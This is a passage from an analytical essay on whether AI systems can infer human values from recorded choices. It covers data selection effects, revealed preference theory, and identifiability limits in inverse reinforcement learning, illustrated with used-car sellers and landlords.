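Selection can favour a strategy even when the people who use it aren't a distinct group. In the used-car illustration, 13 of 100 traders hid defects. If their chats are twice as likely as honest ones to count as successful, a filter on success raises the share of chats that hide defects from 13% to 23%. A developer can then train a model on the surviving chats, have it produce new ones and filter those too. If the model faithfully reproduces the mix of chats it was trained on and the filter stays the same, the share rises to 37% after a second round and 54% after a third, even though no trader has become less honest.

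A filter can also reduce the large landlords' share. If the property firm asks tenants' advisers to rate the letters, and threats are only a fifth as likely to pass as offers, then s = 0.2 and the share drops from 34% to under 10%. These values of a and s are all invented, but they suggest that anyone predicting what a system will learn should first ask what the filter favours, since a strong enough filter can outweigh a large imbalance in who left the records.

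### If the model knows who is acting

The 61% in the landlord example assumes that the model can't tell who sent each letter. In practice, the letters would have letterheads. A model can learn the probability of an action given both the situation and the sender, and would then learn that large property companies threaten eviction and private owners offer instalments, without blending the two. The 95 surviving offers may be plenty to learn from even though threats outnumber them. Where the record doesn't name the sender, the vocabulary, the website or the type of property may still indicate who it was.

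This is a serious objection to predicting behaviour from a group's share of the data. For large language models in particular, much of the training consists of using clues like these to infer what kind of document comes next.

The evidence on how well it works for opinions is mixed. Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish people. They tried three ways of giving the instruction and kept the best one for each question. Most models' answers moved closer to those of the group they were imitating, but the improvement was modest and about the same size for every group, so the models remained better at imitating some groups than others. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may well do better.

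Separate patterns also help only if something selects the right one when the system is in use. If a user requests a letter to a tenant who is two weeks late with the rent and doesn't mention the sender, the model falls back on the overall mix or on whatever its later training made the default. If a large property company deploys the system, the company's letterhead cues the threatening pattern. And if the company has labelled its records by result and asks for the kind of letter that gets rent paid fastest, the model can still threaten the tenant, even if it distinguishes perfectly between the two kinds of landlord.

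## What does a choice reveal about what a person values?

Even if the system knows exactly who sent each letter, and can therefore tell what large landlords, small landlords and tenants each choose, it still has to infer what they value from those choices. Since the 1930s, economists have had a doctrine about this step called revealed preference. In its modest version, an observer can infer people's preferences from the pattern of their choices, while in its bolder version the preferences are nothing more than that pattern.

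### Samuelson's proposal

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to remove from the theory of consumer demand the idea of "utility", or satisfaction, which many economists thought nobody could measure. He wanted to derive the theory's results from restrictions on observable choices alone, as Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024). By the definition in Da Silva and Bonini's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (2026), a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was also affordable has revealed a preference for the basket bought.

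Choices must be consistent to count as a preference. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, someone who chooses x when y is available must not, on another occasion, choose y when x is available. If a shopper buys four loaves and two cheeses one week, then two loaves and three cheeses the next, whether the second purchase breaks the axiom depends on the prices.

| | Loaf | Cheese | Cost of four loaves, two cheeses | Cost of two loaves, three cheeses |
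|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | £2 | £4 | £16 | £16 |
| Second week, if bread gets dearer and cheese cheaper | £3 | £2 | £16 | £12 |
| Second week, if only cheese gets dearer | £2 | £5 | £18 | £19 |

In the first week the shopper has £16 and can afford either basket. If bread then becomes more expensive and the shopper has only £12, they can't afford the old basket, so the two purchases satisfy the axiom. If only cheese becomes more expensive and the shopper spends £19, they could have bought the old basket for £18, so the two choices contradict each other.

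When a person picks one option from every possible menu and the picks obey the axiom, a single ranking accounts for all of them, as Rubinstein and Salant (2008) explain in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*. For shopping baskets, Hendrik Houthakker needed a stronger axiom in 1950, one that also forbids longer loops (x over y, y over z, z over x). In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. The programme had set out to abolish utility but now had a way to calculate it, although "utility" had come to mean only a score that reproduces the ranking. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

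### From "chose" to "is better off"

The axiom tests whether choices are consistent, and sensible people sometimes fail it. Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest takes an apple when there are several but leaves the last one so as not to look greedy. If we record only whether the guest took an apple, the two choices seem to contradict each other, even though the guest's aims were the same both times.

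Consistent choices are little evidence of how well someone is doing. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who has a clear idea of what makes them happy but, because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that makes them least happy. These choices are perfectly consistent, so an economist could write down a utility function that they maximise, but it would rank the options in the reverse order of how happy they make the person.

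Inferring that a person who chose x over y is better off with x requires assuming that people choose what is best for them. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, complained that economists often make this assumption true by definition. They call whatever a person chooses "preferred" and the number attached to it the person's "utility", so everybody counts as maximising their own utility, including altruists and political militants.

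If a nurse pays £1,300 to rent a flat worth £1,000 because one landlord owns everything near the hospital, the choice shows that, given the options, the nurse would rather pay the higher rent than live further away. It doesn't show that the nurse thinks the rent is fair or is content for the landlord to have the extra £300.

### Acting as if one had other preferences

In an earlier paper, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Sen argued that people can choose consistently without revealing their actual preferences. His argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, which applies equally to two traders who share a forecourt and therefore a reputation. Each can tell buyers about faults or hide them, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below rank the outcomes by each trader's earnings, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, with the first trader's number first. They come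 from Lehtinen's *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (2011).

| | Second trader tells | Second trader hides |
|---|---|---|
| First trader tells | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First trader hides | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each trader earns more by hiding, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3 if the other tells, 2 instead of 1 if the other hides). But if both hide, each gets 2, when both could have had 3 by telling. Now suppose both tell, because each keeps to a rule of honest dealing that benefits them both if they both follow it. An observer who assumes people choose what they prefer will conclude that each ranks telling above hiding, although neither does by their own ranking of the outcomes. Acting as if they had a different ranking gets each of them 3 instead of 2, which is better by the ranking they actually have.

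Lehtinen examines a reply from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who holds that payoffs simply record what people would choose. On this view, if a trader would tell when the other tells, the table should have given telling a higher payoff than hiding in that case, and the two were never in a prisoner's dilemma. Lehtinen agrees that traders who both tell can't have been in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs covered all their motives, but denies that their choices in the game could have supplied the payoffs. Neither trader can choose between "we both tell" and "we both hide", since each controls only their own move.

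Binmore's reply works if the numbers are meant to represent everything that motivates the traders, including honesty. It does not help an observer who is judging welfare, because that observer needs to know how well each trader fares.

The same table shows why it is risky to infer from widespread exploitation that the exploiters like the world that way. Two traders who both hide faults get their third choice out of four, and both might vote for a law that forced everyone to disclose, though each would most like to be the only one exempt. A system that inferred from their conduct that they want all traders to hide faults would be wrong.

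Records of people's choices can also leave out what weaker people would prefer to do as a group. Ten tenants may each pay a rent increase because refusing alone means eviction, although all ten would rather refuse together, and the rent ledger will show only that they paid.

### Sympathy and commitment

*Rational Fools* offers an account of why someone might keep to a rule of honest dealing at their own expense. Sen distinguished sympathy, where other people's welfare affects one's own, from commitment, where a concern for others or a principle limits the pursuit of one's own goals. A trader who mentions the gearbox because the thought of a stranded buyer would ruin the weekend is acting from sympathy, and has in effect given up £400 for a better weekend. Another trader would enjoy the weekend either way but mentions the gearbox because hiding it is wrong. This trader is acting from commitment,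 and loses £400 without being any happier for it.

If some choices come from commitment, and commitment can leave people worse off, then choosing something doesn't prove that one is better off with it. As Osmani points out, people make great sacrifices simply because they feel they ought to. An economist might answer that keeping to a principle brings its own satisfaction, which must have been worth at least £400. That is sometimes true, but an economist who insists that it always is assumes the point in dispute.

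Commitments are values, often deeper ones than comfort, so a learner should count them, but not as benefits to the person who acts on them. If a mother skips dinner so that her children can eat, a learner that assumed her choice benefited her would infer that she is better off hungry. An agency that set rations by such inferences would give her less food than anyone else in the house.

People with power often act out of commitment to a role. A letting agent may send eviction notices out of loyalty to an employer, and a fund manager may raise rents out of duty to pensioners. Their recorded choices show what their roles require, and either of them might be glad if the role no longer required it.

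Osmani describes another of Sen's ideas, the meta-ranking, which ranks the preferences a person might have. The trader who loves beating a colleague's sales figures but wishes it mattered less has a preference about preferences, but the sales records reflect only the love of winning.

### What the chooser believed

A choice also depends on what the chooser believes the options are. In a case that Beck borrows from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream. The choice doesn't show that Sam likes wasabi. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, is among those who conclude more generally that an observer can't infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the person believed, because people with the same preferences but different beliefs choose differently. Nor can the observer infer the beliefs from behaviour first, because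 that requires knowing the preferences.

When a trader sells a car without mentioning that the gearbox is faulty, the trader's silence is fairly good evidence of what they will do to a stranger for £400. The buyer believes the car is sound, so their agreement to buy it is evidence only of their preference for a sound car. Deceit therefore distorts the evidence of the victim's preferences much more than the evidence of the deceiver's.

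Powerful people also have false beliefs. A landlord who never meets tenants may think late payers are mostly careless, and threaten eviction when a better-informed landlord would wait a week. The threat reveals a prejudice about tenants as much as a willingness to hurt them.

### Wanting less because there is less to have

In all these cases people had settled preferences that their choices didn't show, but circumstances can also change what people prefer. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, and asked why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies wants that the society itself has reduced.

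Sen often cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The kiln paid men more and promoted only men to skilled work. Jayamma didn't protest and seems to have regarded this as the way things were.

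These cases suggest that having few options can make people want less, and that they then choose accordingly. A government or machine that gives people what their choices suggest they want will therefore give the least to those who have had the least. Surveys don't automatically solve this problem, since the widows were answering questions, not making choices. Presumably the powerful adapt in the opposite direction. A landlord used to prompt payment may come to feel injured by a week's delay.

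This argument is easy to abuse. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against treating poor people's preferences as deformed or assuming they can't think for themselves. Much that looks like acceptance of deprivation is a reasonable trade-off in a bad situation. A woman who defers to her husband's family may be doing so for security that she can't get anywhere else, and may know exactly what she is giving up. Khader reserves the term "adaptive preference" for preferences that damage a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably revise under better ones. Outsiders have to talk to the people concerned to find out whether a case qualifies.

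Changing a person's options also helps show what they value. If the kiln had opened its skilled jobs to women and Jayamma had applied the same morning, we could infer that she had probably wanted one all along. If she hadn't applied, she might have adapted, or distrusted the offer, or liked the job she had. Someone would have had to ask her why, because her decades of carrying bricks under the old rules are consistent with all of these explanations.

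### Recent defences

Most philosophers of economics have rejected the bold version of revealed preference, but several have recently defended it. Christopher Clarke treats "preference" in economics as a technical term: that someone prefers x to y just means that they would choose x in certain circumstances where y is available. A defender can then include the person's beliefs among the circumstances, which answers the example of Sam and the wasabi. The philosopher Francesco Guala objected that this brings psychology back into a theory meant to keep it out.

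Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that drawback but tries to limit it. The theorist has to consult people's beliefs when describing their options, but can still treat preference as a pattern of behaviour. Sam chose "what looked like avocado", and under that description the pattern is a good guide to what Sam will eat next. For Thoma, a feature belongs in the description if believing the option has it would change the choice. Beck replies in the philosophy journal *Ergo* that such a feature makes a difference because the person cares about it, so the description still includes information about motives. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to do without motives entirely. It should worry a forecaster less, since a shop can find out by trial and error which features change what customers buy without knowing why.

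If preferring coffee is just choosing coffee, then "she chose coffee because she preferred it" seems to explain nothing. Vredenburgh (2020) replies in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that this objection relies on the wrong view of explanation, and that a theory can explain choices by showing that many of them fit one pattern. Beck thinks economists also want to know causes, and that a choice can't cause what a preference causes. Suppose a coffee drinker picks coffee over tea, and would also pick a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If somebody nudges the drinker's hand onto the tea, the drinker will still want the coin toss for coffee. Both choices came from something in the drinker that the nudge didn't change.

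Vredenburgh (2024), in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, argues that behavioural preferences can nevertheless explain causally under certain conditions, for example when the environment is a significant cause of the behaviour. The landlord by the hospital meets that condition. Owning the only flats nearby explains much of the £1,300, and many other owners would charge the same there. But such a "preference" largely reflects the owner's position, so a system that inferred it would learn what the location allows an owner to charge and rather little about what this owner cares about.

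### Discarding suspect choices

In papers from 2008 and 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel kept choice as the basis for judging what is good for people, but let the analyst discard a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. One of their examples is an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road and is hit by a car coming from the right. Nobody concludes that the visitor wanted to be hit. They count x as better for a person than y if, in all the situations the analyst keeps, the person never chooses y when x is available. If the remaining choices conflict, their method does not rank the two options.

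Suppose a dealer gives a buyer the same choice three times, between a sound car for £4,000 and one with a failing gearbox for £3,600. Twice the buyer has a mechanic's report and takes the sound car. Once there is no report, and the buyer takes the cheaper one. The scheme doesn't establish which car is better for the buyer when all three choices count, but it ranks the sound car higher once the analyst drops the uninformed choice.

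This handles deceit well, but it concedes something to the critics, because the evidence that makes a choice suspect usually isn't another choice. It does much less about poverty. The nurse understood the lease and signed it, so that choice stays in the record, as do all of Jayamma's years at the kiln. An analyst could also discard choices people made under hardship, but that would remove much of the record of poor people's choices and replace it with the analyst's opinion, which is close to what Khader warned against.

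Removing uninformed choices from a dataset could also skew it towards better-informed people. Landlords with good lawyers make few uninformed choices about leases, while first-time tenants make many, so removing those choices and pooling the rest increases the landlords' share of the data.

### Forecasting and acting on someone's behalf

Someone who uses preferences only to forecast behaviour can ignore many of these critiques as long as conditions stay the same. A lender can predict whether a borrower will repay without knowing whether the borrower acts from sympathy, commitment or fear. The kiln's owner could likewise predict that Jayamma would turn up on Monday without knowing whether she had adapted.

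Choices are harder to forecast when conditions change. In an example that Beck takes from Guala, Tony and Vince both give nothing towards a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects that nobody else will give, and is sorry that the fair won't happen. Vince hates Christmas fairs. If the neighbours start giving, Tony will probably join in and Vince won't. Tony's regret was a clue to this, but an observer who admits only choices as evidence would have to ignore it. Hausman's point about belief therefore matters even to someone who only wants to forecast choices. Sen's prisoner's dilemma also matters if the forecaster wants to know how traders would vote on a disclosure law, and adaptation can matter once better options appear.

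The gap between choosing something and being better off with it causes harm when somebody uses the inferred preference to act for another person, and the same is true of choices made out of commitment. Suppose the nurse asks an AI assistant to negotiate next year's lease. The nurse has signed at £1,300 twice without complaint, and a good forecast would predict a third signature at that rent. The landlord's agent would pay for that forecast, but the nurse's own assistant should conclude from it only that the nurse will put up with paying £1,300. If the assistant mistook £1,300 for the rent the nurse wants, it would open the negotiation at that figure.

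## Can inverse reinforcement learning tell a strategy from a value?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers preferences from choices by calculation. Econometricians use a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that both fields face the same difficulty: several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Because IRL's assumptions are explicit, mathematicians have proved a good deal about when it can separate a strategy from a value, at least for one person acting alone.

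### How the inference works

The learner starts with a description of the person's situation that leaves out the reward. This description lists the states the person can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. It also includes a discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts. For a used-car seller, one state might be "the buyer has asked about the gearbox", and the actions might be to hide a fault or disclose it.

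The learner also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about what someone with a given reward function would do. The simplest model is that people always take the best action. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), summing over every available action b

Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the chance of a mistake approaches zero.

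The learner then uses the model in reverse, inferring the reward function from the recorded actions. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describe this as ordinary Bayesian inference. For each candidate reward function, the learner multiplies how plausible the candidate seemed beforehand by how probable the recorded actions would be if it were correct. Candidates that predict the actions well become more probable, and the rest become less probable.

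### A seller who hides defects

Suppose a seller earns £100 by hiding a defect and £80 by disclosing it, and always hides it. The learner considers three reward functions, each counting £10 as one point: money alone, money plus 2 points for deceiving a buyer, and money plus 1 point for honesty. The table shows what a seller who always takes the action with the higher reward would do under each function, in this market and in two others. Each cell lists the reward for hiding, then the reward for disclosing.

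| Reward function | Hiding earns 10, disclosing 8 | Hiding earns 8, disclosing 9 | Hiding earns 10, disclosing 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money alone | 10 or 8: hides | 8 or 9: discloses | 10 or 9.5: hides |
| Money plus 2 for deceiving | 12 or 8: hides | 10 or 9: hides | 12 or 9.5: hides |
| Money plus 1 for honesty | 10 or 9: hides | 8 or 10: discloses | 10 or 10.5: discloses |

All three predict that the seller hides faults in the first market, so a million recorded sales there would not help this learner choose between them. In the second market, perhaps one where buyers warn their friends, only a seller who enjoys deceiving people still hides faults. To distinguish a seller who cares only about money from one who also likes honesty, the learner needs something like the third market, where honesty costs so little that a small liking for it changes the decision.

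A learner that uses the Boltzmann model can learn more from the first market because it expects slips. With β = 1, a seller who cares only about money would hide 88% of faults there, compared with 98% for a seller who enjoys deceiving and 73% for one who likes honesty. The rate of slips is therefore evidence of how much the seller wants to hide faults.

That clue can mislead. Suppose the learner initially assigns equal probability to all three reward functions, then observes the seller hide ten faults in a row. It then assigns about 72% probability to enjoyment of deceit, 24% to money alone and 4% to a liking for honesty. But a seller who cares only about money and never makes mistakes would also hide all ten, and in that case the learner would be mistaking a well-executed strategy for a value.

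A correct inference would not protect buyers either. If the learner infers that the seller wants only money, and the firm builds a sales system to maximise that reward, the system will disclose faults in the second market, which a clone of the seller's behaviour in the first might not do. But wherever hiding faults earns more money, the system will hide them as the seller did. The inferred reward function accurately describes what the seller wants, which does not include the buyers' interests.

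### When a means looks like an end

Money is usually a means to something else, such as a parent's care, so even "money alone" may describe a strategy rather than a value. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring work will predict 99% of the days correctly. A learner that understands the goal could predict all 100, but a few small errors about how the work serves the goal would make it less accurate than the first learner. Training that rewards only accurate prediction could therefore favour the account that mistakes the means for the end.

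Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that people pursue goals in recognisable ways, so understanding the goal should improve many small predictions. They reply that researchers once expected a similar advantage from language models built around the tree structure of grammar, but simpler models predicted text better. That comparison predates today's large language models, which can learn a lot about goals because people often write about what they are trying to achieve.

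Sales logs are less useful for this. They typically cover many sellers for a few minutes each and stop when the buyer signs, so they don't show what the seller wanted the money for.

### Units, environments and rationality

Some of the ambiguity in IRL is only a matter of units. Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which action is best. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes therefore describe the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh (2016) call this representational ambiguity in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also include the fact that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since somebody who cares about nothing might do anything.

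The seller's case is an example of what they call experimental ambiguity, which comes from observing someone in too few environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Square y may also be rewarding, but if it only affects which of several equally short paths the agent takes, the learner can't infer that. Moving the walls makes it possible to find out. If the agent goes to y whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y is rewarding, and the learner can start to estimate how rewarding.

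Amin and Singh proved that a learner with complete control over the environment can remove this ambiguity for an agent that always acts optimally. The learner first makes the agent choose between pairs of states until it finds the best and the worst. It then makes the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Because each experiment can test many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Nobody has this kind of control over a car market, but a firm can run a modest version of the experiment by changing its sellers' commission.

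A further kind of ambiguity survives all such experiments. It arises when the learner doesn't know how rational the person is.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann analysed this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function explain someone's behaviour if applying the planner to the reward function produces the observed policy.

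For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is. Observed behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function unless the learner assumes something about the planner.

They also construct three degenerate explanations, which fit perfectly but explain nothing. For the seller who always hides defects, they look like this.

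| What the seller wants | How the seller plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing: every outcome scores 0 | Hides defects regardless of reward |
| To hide defects: hiding scores 1, disclosing 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate score |
| Not to hide defects: hiding scores −1, disclosing 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate score |

If "wants money and pursues it competently" fits the seller's behaviour, then so does "hates money and is perfectly bad at avoiding it". Watching the seller in more markets can't show which explanation is right, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves every prediction the same.

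Someone might act on the wrong explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show how bad this could be. Whatever policy a system follows, some reward function would make its loss at least half the worst loss possible in its environment. Without assumptions about the planner, the system can't rule out that reward function.

Mirror-image sellers are implausible, but the same problem arises between two explanations that managers might disagree about. The seller may care more about money than honesty, or may care more about honesty but repeat, out of habit, a script learned from a dishonest boss. The first explanation places the exploitation in the reward function, and the second places it in the planner. A learner that always attributed exploitation to the reward function would mistake bad habits for values, while one that always attributed it to the planner could treat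 any cruelty as a mistake.

### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

When many theories fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would help IRL find the right explanation of behaviour, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together.

Applying the planner to the reward function generates the person's policy, so a description of the two can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The degenerate explanations come close to this minimum, because each consists of the policy plus a line or two of code, such as "do this regardless of reward". A sensible explanation can be turned into its opposite by adding just two minus signs, one to the planner and one to the reward function. A learner that favours short programs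 will therefore score the degenerate explanations at least about as highly as any other, and will score a sensible explanation and its opposite almost equally.

The sensible explanation is probably much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how big they are. For example, people will pay more for a product after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of a sensible explanation. Their argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could be designed in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. The mirror-image result needs this assumption too, but it doesn't depend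 on the unproved claim.

People judge each other's motives every day and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so their agreement must rest partly on assumptions that don't come from observation alone, about what people want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and one possible remedy is to give some of them to the learner.

### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

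Most IRL methods get around the theorem by fixing the planner in advance, usually as optimal or Boltzmann-rational, though real people are neither. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how much error in this assumption a learner can tolerate before it infers a badly wrong reward function. They call two reward functions identical if both rank all policies in the same order, and measure larger differences on a scale up to 1. In a longer article building on this work, they also apply an easier test, which requires only that the inferred reward function have the same best policies as the true one.

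The model that assumes perfect choices fails both tests if it contains any error. The Boltzmann model does better, as the table shows.

| What the Boltzmann learner gets wrong | Consequence for the inferred reward function |
|---|---|
| How often the person slips (β) | Still ranks all policies correctly |
| The pattern of slips, though the best action remains the most common | Still finds the best policies, but may misrank others |
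| The person's discount rate | No guarantee, however small the error |
| The chance that an action leads to an outcome | No guarantee, however small the error |
| The observed behaviour itself, by a small amount | No guarantee |

A small error about discounting can make a learner reject the true reward function. Suppose a reward next month counts for 90% of the same reward today, and the seller's true reward function includes an extra term that makes hiding a fault bring −900 at once and +1,000 a month later. At 90% the extra term is worth exactly zero, so it does not affect what the seller does. At 89% it is worth −10, which cuts the value of hiding from 10 to 0 and makes disclosing, at 8, the better choice. A learner that wrongly assumed 89% would therefore expect a seller with this reward function to disclose faults, and would reject the function after seeing the seller hide them.

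Probabilities can cause the same problem. A term that adds −900 if the buyer makes a claim and +100 if not has an expected value of zero when the chance of a claim is 10%, and −10 when it is 11%.

These hidden terms also explain why an inferred reward function may not transfer. Skalse and Abate proved that if people are Boltzmann-rational, the learner ranks policies correctly for the environment it observed. The guarantee no longer holds when the reward function is used where the discount rate or the probabilities differ. A learner can therefore predict the seller perfectly at a roadside lot and still have the wrong reward function for a small town.

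No real seller values losing 900 now and gaining 1,000 next month for its own sake. The proofs cover the worst case among all conceivable reward functions, most of which are nothing like human motives. The distance measure also ignores how strongly someone cares. If a seller is almost indifferent and hides 51% of faults, a few misrecorded sales could reverse the inferred preference, which is a large error by this measure even though the seller would hardly mind. The results are a good reason to check IRL before trusting it, but they are much weaker evidence about how often it fails.

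### People who change their minds

A more realistic model of people doesn't remove the problem. Standard models assume that a person discounts by the same proportion for each step of delay, but people often give extra weight to immediate outcomes. Skalse and Abate (2025) illustrate this with a gym membership in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step later has a reward of 30. If a delay of t steps divides a reward by 1 + t, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the person joins. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

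A seller might similarly intend all week to tell the next buyer about the gearbox, and then think of the commission when the buyer sits down. Whether this seller values honesty depends on whether the plan or the final choice should count, and we can't settle that from the sales record. Skalse and Abate proved a related limit on what we can infer from behaviour, which holds even with unlimited data and a correct model of how the person discounts. In nearly any environment where each episode has a fixed maximum length, two reward functions can produce the same behaviour in someone who discounts inconsistently, yet make different policies optimal for someone who discounts consistently.

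A learner that ignores people's bias towards the present can become confident in a false conclusion about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans simulated learners watching Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it to the last day. After six days, a learner that assumed Alice was rational apart from random slips was very confident that she didn't care about the task. A learner that allowed for present bias never became confident of that.

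### What narrows the ambiguity

Alice's case also shows that a little knowledge of human bias can help. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this more widely in *Human irrationality*. They simulated people with one bias at a time, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated sense of control, and measured how well a learner recovered each simulated person's reward function.

When the learner had a correct model of people's bias, it could often infer the reward functions of biased people more easily than those of rational ones. In one simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever of these they had, so the learner gave the true one a probability of about 25% (as a geometric average), no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only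 three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and this probability rose to about 50%. Similarly, in the used-car example, a perfect seller hides every fault in the first market under all three reward functions, whereas one who makes mistakes reveals something about how much hiding faults matters to them.

A learner that treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the person's behaviour altogether. Knowing the right type of bias was often enough for a large improvement, even if the learner got the bias's strength wrong. This is encouraging, but each simulated person had only one bias, and real people have many at once. The 2026 paper *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* takes up a related case, in which the person is still learning how to get what they want.

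Varied environments help too. Earlier proofs show that watching an expert in as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify a reward function that transfers. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on these proofs with a learner that tries to choose the most informative environment to watch next. This learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward function.

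These results rest on strong assumptions. The learner is given the features that might matter to the expert and how reliably the expert acts, and only has to find the features' weights within a known limit. If the assumed reliability is wrong, the extra error grows only in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour. That is much milder than the failures in Skalse and Abate's proofs, which cover different errors and mostly far less restricted reward functions. Suitable features and limits would rule out a seller with a taste for −900 now and +1,000 next month.

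Another approach assumes that nobody acts optimally and limits how far each person can fall short of the best available reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does this for several demonstrators and keeps only the reward functions that fit all of them. Suppose we know that a seller never falls more than 1 point short, and the seller hides a fault when hiding it earns 8 points and disclosing it earns 9. The seller could value only money, since hiding the fault would then lose 1 point, but could not also value honesty at 1 point, since hiding it would then lose 2. The limit has to come from something other than the seller's behaviour, and combining several sellers this way makes sense only if they want the same things.

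Restricting the candidates has worked at scale where the possible motives are fairly plain. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers applied IRL to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of IRL to a real-world problem. But drivers rarely choose routes that take advantage of someone else, so this success is weak evidence of how IRL would handle a dishonest seller.

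A restricted list of explanations helps only if it includes the true one. If the list contains money and enjoyment of deceit but not habit, the learner will mistake a seller's habit for one of the other two. It can make similar errors if it is wrong about which options a person had, or if it treats a negotiation as though only one side were making choices.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out learning people's values from behaviour alone, with no assumptions about how people think. In that sense the strong version of the third premise is true, but this limit has nothing to do with power, because a learner without assumptions would be just as unable to understand a generous seller as a dishonest one.

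The theorems also show that roughly correct assumptions alone do not guarantee a roughly correct answer. They do not establish how often a learner with sensible assumptions, a short list of plausible motives and varied data would go wrong. The simulations suggest that such a learner can do quite well, but its answers are harder to check for real people, whose true reward functions are unknown.

The weak version of the premise, that actual learners tend to confuse strategies with values, is most plausible where exploitation is always profitable. To tell a car seller's love of money from a love of deceit, the learner needs sales in which hiding the fault would have cost the seller money. The landlord with the only flats near the hospital always makes more by charging £1,300 a month than £1,000, so the learner can't tell from years of leases whether this landlord enjoys squeezing tenants, is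 indifferent to them, or would lower the rent for a modest tax break. A car firm can find out more about its sellers by changing their commission, but a developer who has only the landlord's records can't run a similar experiment.

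## What does behaviour show when people choose under unequal power?

The results on inverse reinforcement learning so far mostly concern one person acting alone. A job offer or a rent negotiation involves two people, and each affects what an observer can learn about the other. The weaker person may have had fewer options than the observer imagines. The stronger person may rarely deal with anyone who can easily refuse, so the observer doesn't see how they would treat someone who could.

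### What else could the person have done?

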